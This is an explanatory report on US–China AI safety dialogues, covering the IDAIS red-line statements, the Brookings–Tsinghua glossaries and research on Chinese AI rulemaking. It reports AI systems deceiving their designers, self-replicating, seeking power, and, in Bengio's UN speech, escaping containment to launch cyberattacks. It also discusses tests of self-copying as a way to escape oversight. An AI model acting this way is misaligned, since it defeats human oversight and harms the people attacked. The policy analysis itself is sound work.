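Scientists meet for a few days at each International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), usually with some policy specialists and company researchers. The meeting ends with a public statement that participants sign by name. The five dialogues so far took place near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026.

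### Who runs the dialogues

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang was once president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions at a country house near Oxford.

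Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop that first meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide had studied China's AI progress and policy at GovAI, and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta. Heide also helped write the IAPS guide to running such dialogues, which came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement.

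According to one FAR.AI page, the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) separated from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, but another, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, announced on 1 May 2025 that the transfer was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. Besides the dialogues, SAIF does research, advises other nonprofits and runs workshops, according to its *Our mission*.

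SAIF has found new partners for each meeting, often institutions led by people who already take part. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford institute that co-hosted the London meeting, had signed three earlier statements. People from the host institutions often sign the statements too. In Beijing, the signatories included the chairman, founding chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of AI.

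According to the lists on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 4 of the 19 signatories at Oxford were based in mainland China, as were 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai.

Officials do not appear to negotiate the text of the statements. In Beijing, the participants discussed technical and policy questions on the first day and agreed on a statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, policy experts and former heads of state similarly joined after the scientists had worked on the statement. This lets officials hear a proposal without being responsible for its wording.

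### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first dialogue took place in October 2023, before the 31st, according to CHAI's press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). IDAIS's website gives the date as 31 October, which was the day of the release. The timing let the scientists publish just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

The four conveners all signed. Other signatories included the American physicist Max Tegmark and, from China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI. They wanted governments to:

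- register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them;
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make developers of frontier models submit to independent audits and share their risk assessments with the authorities;
- define red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, along with all its copies.

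They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion. They did not say what the red lines should be.

### Beijing, March 2024

The second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March, produced the list. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner whose work helped create modern AI, signed for the first time, alongside Bengio and Russell. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Two others worked at companies that build large models: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

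IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people have explicitly approved this and help to do it. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well. Because the rule requires both approval and assistance, a company could break it by telling a model to train its successor and then leaving it to work alone.
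- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly", so a regulator would have to decide whether, say, an AI agent that acquires extra computing power to finish a task has gone too far.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. A tester would have to choose what to compare the model with, such as an internet search or a textbook.
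- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross one of the other lines. This is much narrower than a ban on lying. Its purpose is to protect the tests that the other rules depend on.

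Most of these rules limit what a system is able to do, which is stricter than limiting what it does. A model that could empty a bank's accounts would break the cyberattack rule even if it had never attacked anyone. The power-seeking rule is an exception because it limits what a system does.

To enforce the red lines, the signatories proposed that countries register large models and training runs. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross a red line.

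### Venice, September 2024

The third dialogue, co-hosted by the Berggruen Institute from 5 to 8 September, dealt mainly with enforcement. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Xue and Fu signed again, and so did Hinton, who joined remotely, as Meaghan Tobin reported in The New York Times. New signatories included the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

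Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who has signed several of the statements, asked Tobin "who are you going to call?" if people found in six months that models were starting to improve themselves.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes a three-part response. For emergency preparedness, each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that countries adopt minimum measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and agreeing on tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). The authorities would also write a global plan for severe incidents.

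Under the **safety assurance** proposal, regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts gave their approval. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks could shut it down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

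Safety cases are common in other industries where failures kill people, but it may be too early to use them for AI. The signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and that the science needed to control advanced systems did not yet exist. They were in effect asking developers to stop at the threshold until it did.

The third part was **verification research**, or work on ways to check claims about safety. Governments would first want to confirm a developer's test results, and whether its promised safeguards were in place, without seeing trade secrets. Later they might check on each other, including whether a rival had declared a large training run. The signatories suggested outside audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted governments and philanthropists in many countries to share the cost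 so that no single funder could control the results.

### Shanghai, July 2025

SAIF held the fourth dialogue from 22 to 25 July with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It dealt with deception by AI systems and the risk of their escaping human control. The prominent attendees IDAIS names are Hinton, Yao, Russell, Fu, Xue, Hadfield, Trager and Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director. Zhou is not listed as a signatory of the dialogue's statement. Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, but IDAIS does not name them as attending.

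The signatories again had three requests:

- Governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, try to break their safeguards, and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards at the end.

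Concordia AI, whose founder Brian Tse signed the Shanghai statement, acknowledged that much of it repeated earlier ones. But it saw the earlier statements as mostly placing extreme risks in the future, whereas in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The signatories also had closer ties to the Chinese state than before. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the state on policy, tests AI models and helps write standards. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, signed too.

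### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April. SAIF hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and all four original conveners took part. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the statement in English and Chinese as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

This time the scientists focused on misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. They expected that within a year, people with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had previously had. They thought some damage was already likely, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements had named neither country.

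On cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release, backed by a legal compact, not just voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to the most capable models to repair weaknesses, while other users would have to prove their identity. Governments would strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and share information about attacks.

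They wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and government tests of whether AI models help experts or non-experts misuse biology. They also asked developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. That request matters a good deal in China because many of the leading models there are open.

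The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translator's slip, but it is safer to read both versions before relying on a statement as evidence of agreement.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Meeting | Red lines | What developers would have to show | Money for safety |
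|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Define them, and shut down any system that crosses one | That systems will not cross the lines, to regulators' satisfaction | One third of AI research and development budgets |
| Beijing, 2024 | Five named lines | The same, through tests, guarantees or proofs | One third, from developers and government funders |
| Venice, 2024 | Beijing's lines, plus early-warning thresholds | A safety case, with independent audits | Global funds worth a "significant fraction" of AI research spending |
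| Shanghai, 2025 | Verifiable lines on behaviour | Rigorous evaluations and monitoring | Investment in systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | None by that name; capability thresholds for cyberattacks | Tests before release, with delays where needed | Public funding for defences and safety research, with no set share |

The practical advice became more specific over time. At Oxford the scientists asked for audits in general terms, while in London they told governments which systems to protect and developers which training data to filter. Later statements also dropped several of the more ambitious demands. The Beijing statement does not require a system to shut down as soon as it crosses a line, the Venice statement omits the one-third spending target, and the London statement omits compulsory registration of models.

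Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, also received less emphasis in London, where the scientists mentioned it mostly as a future danger. The change brought them closer to Treasury Secretary Bessent's aim for the official talks, though they may simply have been responding to how quickly AI had improved at hacking. Either way, the change is relevant to funders who support IDAIS mainly because they worry about loss of control.

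The demands that a government could meet by passing a law are the easiest to check. Anyone can find out whether a country requires DNA screening, model registration or tests before release. The spending target is harder to check, because a company would have to disclose its spending and would probably define safety research broadly. Nobody could check compliance with the ban on "unduly" seeking power without first agreeing on what "unduly" means.

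In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua CISS, Dong Ting suggests that scientists from the US and China could work out how to check an AI system without exposing trade secrets. Dong adds that expecting verification to remove politics entirely would be naive, since somebody still has to decide where the red lines go and where the test data come from.

### Honouring the red line on cyberattacks

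To obey the Beijing rule on cyberattacks as written, a company would first need to put a figure on "serious financial losses". It would then test its model on realistic copies of company networks with the safeguards switched off, because the rule covers what the model can do, even if it would normally refuse. If the model carried out a damaging attack without human help, the company would have to remove the ability or abandon the model. Checking users' identities would not be enough. Finally, the company would show its evidence to a regulator with the power to stop a release.

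A government would need to know which companies were training such models, employ people who could repeat the tests, and be willing to ban a popular product. It would also have to apply the rule to its own military and intelligence agencies, which want these abilities. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) called it naive to think that China and Western powers were not already automating cyberattacks. The article offered no evidence for this, but the signatories had not exempted governments from the red lines.

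The leading developers have not kept to this rule. By April 2026 the London signatories had written that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment and "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He did not say how much the attacks cost, so they may not have caused the serious losses that the rule describes. But a system that can escape containment and coordinate attacks by itself is at least very close to what the scientists in Beijing wanted to prevent.

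The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have done part of the work. Their framework, published in July 2025, sets red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. A follow-up report examined 18 advanced models for signs of crossing these thresholds. This covers the testing, but the framework is only guidance, and no regulator has to approve a model before its release.

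The London scientists seem to have accepted that a complete ban was no longer realistic, since their plan to give trusted defenders early access assumes that models with advanced hacking abilities will exist. They had good reason, because a model that can find a weakness for an engineer to repair can often exploit it too. The Shanghai version of the red lines fits this situation better, since a ban on carrying out attacks would still allow models capable of them. But it offers less protection, because people would learn that a model had crossed the line only after it had attacked someone.

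### Signatories who already agree

Silicon UK reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the statement in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there about red lines. This is not very surprising, since people who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme AI risk are mostly worried about it already. There would probably have been less agreement if more sceptics had attended.

The list of signatories supports this criticism. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Gleave and Heide run the organisations behind the dialogues. None of the signatories to those four statements was working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or serving as an American official. Some signatories also meet elsewhere. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Hu Naying and SAIF's Saad Siddiqui, who both signed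 in Shanghai, as participants.

The signatures are also not binding. Bowman's signature does not commit Anthropic, and a professor who signs has no authority over a ministry. Zhang Peng is a partial exception because, as chief executive of Zhipu AI, he could have ordered the company to test its models against the Beijing red lines, although signing did not oblige him to.

The organisers say they aim to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policy, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). If he is right, it matters much less that the signatories agreed beforehand. But Zhang is one of the conveners, and he gave no examples.

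The statements are useful mainly because people outside the meetings doubt that Chinese and Western experts agree on AI safety. An American official who believes that Chinese experts regard AI safety as a Western trick can see that a former vice foreign minister and staff of a leading Chinese standards body signed the same text as Hinton and Bengio. Their signatures show that prominent Chinese experts can endorse strong warnings in public, which is hard to learn from a private meeting, though they don't show that Beijing agrees with those warnings.

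SAIF could answer more of the criticism by asking company signatories to report what their employers have done about earlier statements. It could also invite more sceptics, though the resulting text would be weaker. One of the group's main ideas already has wider support. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The scientists in Beijing had called for international institutions with enforcement powers two and a half years earlier, but they may not have inspired the later appeal.

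## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and other talks between policy experts

Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security studies, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Most participants are security scholars, former officials or retired officers. They keep their discussions private, but they have published two sets of definitions, one American and one Chinese, which show where the two sides use the same terms differently.

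### How it began and who pays

Tsinghua CISS held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. People from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, who chaired the centre, whether the two institutions could start their own dialogue, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a January 2025 webinar (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025, transcript).

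Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, said at the same event that the founders were worried about an arms race. The AI system AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players at Go, and people in both capitals were talking about a race. The two governments hardly discussed the subject, so each might build up its military AI simply because it expected the other to. Meserole also thought that rules on nuclear weapons had started between the two Cold War superpowers and then spread, and he hoped that rules on AI might do the same.

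Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, leads the American team. He said in January 2025 that the two sides had held 11 rounds, all of them in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. They had held 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Attendance has also grown, from more than 20 people at the fifth round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* (2021), to over 40 at the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026.

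Both hosts name donors but not amounts. In April 2024 Brookings credited the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Tsinghua CISS thanked Minderoo in its account of that June's round in Bali, *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kahl said at the webinar that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. At Founders Pledge's estimate of $100,000 to $300,000 a session, 14 rounds would have cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million, though the video rounds were presumably cheaper.

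Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, also said at the webinar that the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This overstates the glossary's role, because the two teams had already agreed on the principle by April 2024, four months before they published any definitions.

### How the two teams work

Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, a scholar of military law and the head of a laboratory that studies how people work with computers. The list ends by mentioning a few important members "who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot tell exactly who takes part.

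Smaller groups do some of the work. One writes definitions, and another simulates typical military uses of AI to find out what could go wrong and which rules or emergency procedures might help. In 2024, Tsinghua CISS said the second group planned to publish its scenarios. Two years later, Xiao and colleagues mentioned project reports and three reports on terminology, but no scenarios.

By April 2024 the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should follow the laws of war, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate force, and that they need appropriate human oversight or control. This was a modest result, because the Pentagon already required human judgment over the use of force and China had endorsed the same legal principles in a 2022 paper for the United Nations.

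Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original goals of opening a channel and building trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions moved "haltingly" between 2019 and 2024, and that the two countries may find it easier to agree on how AI affects society than on military security. These are the organisers' own judgments, so the admissions of slow progress are probably more reliable than the claim of success.

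### The parallel glossaries

Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS joined the dialogue in 2023 through the terminology group. At the webinar, she recalled that everyone wanted to manage AI's risks but kept having to ask what those risks were. Some of the dangers they discussed were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

The group decided to have each team define terms separately, where possible from its own government's documents, and then compare the results, rather than write shared definitions. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and by the interim report of April 2024 they had worked through 25 together. The first American definitions came out on 30 August 2024. For the next instalment, the teams discussed 20 terms about risk in Munich in February 2025 and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks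 (Part I)* (2025). They added "loss of control" on 20 January 2026 and were still discussing it in Munich three weeks later.

The American entries below come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese ones come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

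| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is able to override it | Divided into "unacceptable" weapons, which nobody can stop once activated, and "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |
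| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not follow the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The United States and China differ widely over autonomous weapons. China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one with at least five features: it is lethal, works without any human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of the circumstances or target, and learns in ways that people cannot predict. A drone with a recall button that finds and attacks its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it does not meet China's definition of an unacceptable one because somebody can stop it.

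Suppose a group of such drones approached Taiwan, and an American officer asked over a hotline whether they were autonomous weapons. A Chinese officer could truthfully say that China had deployed no unacceptable autonomous weapons. The American might wrongly conclude that a person would approve each attack. The same difference in definitions would affect a treaty. A ban on weapons with all five features would constrain either country very little, since few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop.

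The Chinese definition of meaningful human control may be the stricter one. Under it, people confirm the target and the strike, whereas a trained operator could satisfy the American definition by launching a well-tested weapon and letting it choose among lawful targets. But the Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term in China, so the team's definition does not show what the Chinese armed forces do.

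### What "loss of control" would mean on a hotline

Both definitions of loss of control cover an AI system that people can no longer supervise. The Chinese definition also covers a system that fails to do what people intended, even if they can still switch it off. It also includes cases in which extremists use an AI model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would normally call that misuse, because the model is doing what its user asked.

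If a Chinese naval drone rammed an American ship, Beijing might call to say that it had lost control of the drone. Beijing might mean that the drone had misread its sensors and that its operators had since shut it down, but Washington might conclude that nobody could stop it, or others like it, and order its ships to open fire. Xiao and colleagues warn of a related danger, that governments will increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts because they cannot tell the two apart.

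The Chinese definition also raises the question of who is responsible. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote it, suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. Under the looser test, a state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. Under the stricter test of "effective control", someone must prove that the state ordered the particular act. A government that built a drone swarm and planned its mission but never ordered a certain strike would have control under the looser test but not the stricter one. Li does not choose between them, but a government that wanted to avoid blame would prefer the stricter test.

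The glossaries cannot settle such a dispute, because neither is official. They can prompt an official to ask a second question, such as whether the operators can still stop the drone, but only if the official knows they exist. In China Focus, Yaqi Li points out that no process brings the definitions into the work of the American standards agency, and suggests that the agency appoint someone to keep in touch with Track II participants. Li also calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced, which is hard to accept, since many of the American entries are quotations from Pentagon documents.

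### Choosing topics

Organisers of a dialogue have to find subjects that both sides are willing to discuss and can discuss without giving away secrets. One study addresses the first problem and another the second.

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, looked for common ground. Working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they compared more than 40 policy documents from the American and Chinese governments and from companies in both countries. They set aside subjects that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing quarrels, and then considered who should discuss the rest:

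- **Governments** should talk about testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from terrorists and other non-state actors.
- **Governments and companies** should explore technical standards for reliability and for tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.
- **Industry groups** should include Chinese companies, or hold separate talks with them, particularly on ways to show where a piece of digital content came from.
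- **Track II participants** should discuss new approaches to safety and governance, especially where the two sides already think alike.

Documents are a sensible place to start because anyone can check them, and a Chinese expert takes less risk by discussing something Beijing has already endorsed. But governments often write down principles they do not intend to follow. Organisers who look only for agreement may also avoid subjects where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams learned more from their disagreement about autonomous weapons than they would have from a term both governments defined the same way.

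In its 2024 list of dialogue topics, IAPS left out subjects likely to leak technical knowledge or reveal a country's capabilities. The list includes how companies carry out risk assessments and outside audits, whether a country should have one AI regulator or several, what complying with a red line would mean, and what published research implies about AI accidents. Guest and Williams, who wrote the list, were unsure whether American export controls on chips belonged on the agenda.

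They also looked for safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, and recommended three:

- **Multi-agent safety** aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading programs helped to cause a sudden fall in financial markets. No single country can solve this alone if the systems belong to many owners.
- **Power aversion** aims to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that it was not told to seek. A system trained in this way may be less useful for some tasks, so a rival gains little from learning how to do it.
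- **Anomaly detection** raises an alarm when a system behaves unusually. It is a safeguard, and false alarms can even slow the system down.

Any of these could still reveal something about the system it was built for. A filter that an American shares to block requests about making weapons might also help a Chinese company censor political content, because China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

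### Putting one topic through the test

Suppose an organiser wants a session on testing whether an AI model can copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control. By IAPS's reasoning, the organiser would first ask what kind of ability the test measures. Tests for offensive abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, are a poor choice because testers often have to draw out the ability with special instructions or extra training, and a rival could use the same techniques to make a weapon. Self-copying could be called an evasive ability because it would help a model escape human oversight. A rival has less reason to want that, so the topic passes this check.

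The organiser would then consider whether the details could help someone build better AI. They might, because engineers who test for self-copying often give the model tools and software that let it work through long tasks by itself. The same software would improve an AI agent built for any other purpose. Speakers should therefore leave out unpublished software and techniques.

Advice can also reveal how advanced a developer's models are. If a tip is useful only to someone with a very advanced model, an engineer who offers it more or less admits to having one. Even news that a company has started testing whether its models can copy themselves might suggest that they are close to being able to.

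After these exclusions, the participants could still discuss published methods. For example, testers can simulate a model's dangerous actions, such as sending fraudulent emails, so that nobody gets hurt. They can also allow for the chance that later training will make the model more capable than it looks now. The two sides could also compare views on how much access an outside auditor needs. These topics are enough for a useful session, though the engineers would probably learn more from the excluded material.

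IAPS's division between offensive and evasive abilities has become harder to apply since 2024. The AI agents that Bengio described to the UN Security Council had both escaped and launched cyberattacks. Breaking out of a secure computer may require the same skills as breaking into it, so a test of escape can partly be a test of hacking. Organisers should therefore treat sessions on escape more cautiously than the list suggests.

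Knight and Singer's proposal is close to IAPS's in practice, although it would let the two countries compare how they test whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds. Knight and Singer would keep secret how experts got the model to help, which is the part that worries IAPS.

The first terms the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed in 2024 were mostly about weapons. Their later meeting in Munich covered loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, biological security and ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). Discussions of these subjects can deal with the technology itself much more directly than comparisons of military doctrines do.

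### Other talks

In September 2026 NPR described a "sprawling network" of similar meetings. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, told NPR that Chinese participants now admit their country is behind in some areas but regard AI as too important not to discuss. CSIS runs a dialogue on economics that includes AI. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in it, said such talks give each side a "road map" of how the other might react. He added that they need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

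The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs talks that include people from industry. In October 2025, it and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing, where participants discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. The conversations were off the record, but the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) gives the group's recommendations and lists its members.

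Staff of AI companies also attended unofficial meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Company staff are useful participants because they know things about the newest models that academics don't. But IAPS notes that developers may hesitate to send employees for fear that they will reveal what the company has achieved internally.

Tsinghua CISS has also built a European counterpart to the Brookings talks. It held four rounds with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). These talks give the Chinese experts another place to test their ideas if relations with Washington get worse.

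### Private talks and signed statements

Some people have taken part in both IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Fu Ying, for example, helped start the Brookings talks and has signed several IDAIS statements. But scientists at IDAIS are expected to sign a public statement. A retired Chinese colonel who discusses how an army might use AI in a war would probably refuse to do that, and some of his colleagues do not want anyone to know they attended. Private meetings may therefore be the only way to hold talks on military subjects.

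Because the Brookings talks are private, their results are much harder to judge than those of IDAIS, which publishes statements that anyone can compare with the laws governments later pass. Only the people who were present can say whether the Brookings talks changed a Chinese officer's mind, and most of those who have spoken publicly also help to run the dialogue.

The glossaries avoid a weakness of joint statements, which tend to use vague words because the signatories must agree on every one. The scientists in Beijing, for example, wrote that no AI system should "unduly" increase its power. If the American and Chinese signatories had each defined "unduly", the statement would have looked less united, but a regulator would have learned more from it.

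## Western research on how China governs AI

Americans at a dialogue have no easy way to check a Chinese participant's claim that Beijing takes AI risks seriously. Researchers who read Chinese can check it better by translating laws and drafts, working out who wrote them, and comparing what officials promise with what companies then have to do.

Translating Chinese AI policy takes judgment because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Party document that calls for AI *anquan* might be about preventing a catastrophe, keeping hackers out of a model or censoring its answers. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever the context does not make the meaning clear. A reader who sees only one of the two English words could easily conclude that China shares Western fears, or that it cares only about censorship.

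### How Carnegie traces a rule

Matt Sheehan's project at the Carnegie Endowment, which has received about $1 million from Open Philanthropy, tries to explain where Chinese AI rules come from. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls the method reverse engineering. He starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and looks for where each one first appeared. This led him to a model with four layers, which he calls a "policy funnel":

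- **Events:** a new technology or a scandal creates a problem.
- **Xi Jinping and Party ideology:** these shape how officials understand the problem and rule out some solutions.
- **The "world of ideas":** scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
- **The bureaucracy:** ministries and Party bodies write the rule and bargain over it.

Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules took place in the last two.

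Sheehan's fullest example is the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, news stories or products a person sees. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he traces it to Toutiao, a popular news app made by ByteDance. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The Party had long decided which stories Chinese media featured, and could always hold a person responsible for the choice. Later that month its main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that algorithms made editors more necessary than ever. In April 2018 regulators ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

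The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, had experience punishing companies but little technical expertise for writing rules. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank whose staff later signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, led the work. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted a self-discipline pledge, and turned its technical requirements into a certificate for news algorithms. The CAC had been working on recommendation algorithms for about three years when the Party's Central Committee listed them in December 2020 among many legal issues to address by 2025.

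Part of the regulation has a different origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The CAC's draft, published eleven months later, required companies that schedule workers by algorithm to protect their pay and rest. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted this requirement. Their account is much stronger evidence than the timing alone, although Sheehan does not name them.

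The text itself went through roughly these steps:

1. A bureau of the CAC wrote a draft with outside lawyers and engineers. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write passages.
2. The CAC's other bureaus commented, followed by other ministries.
3. The CAC published the draft for public comment in August 2021.
4. It revised the draft and sent it round the ministries again.
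5. The CAC and three other agencies signed the final version on 31 December 2021, and it took effect the following March.

One of the three was the antitrust regulator, and the final version included a new ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks the regulator probably requested the ban.

He has to infer such things because most of the drafting happens in private. He can often show that people were discussing an idea before it became a rule, but not how the drafters came to adopt it. For example, the idea for the regulation's registry of algorithms could have come from a Chinese legal scholar who called for one in 2016, or from an expert consulted by the CAC who had pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

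The New York example suggests that Western work can reach Chinese policymakers without a meeting, which matters to anyone choosing between research and dialogue. Sheehan also found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and one cited a Carnegie video. Research on China may therefore inform people in China as well as in the West, though a funder can hardly plan on it.

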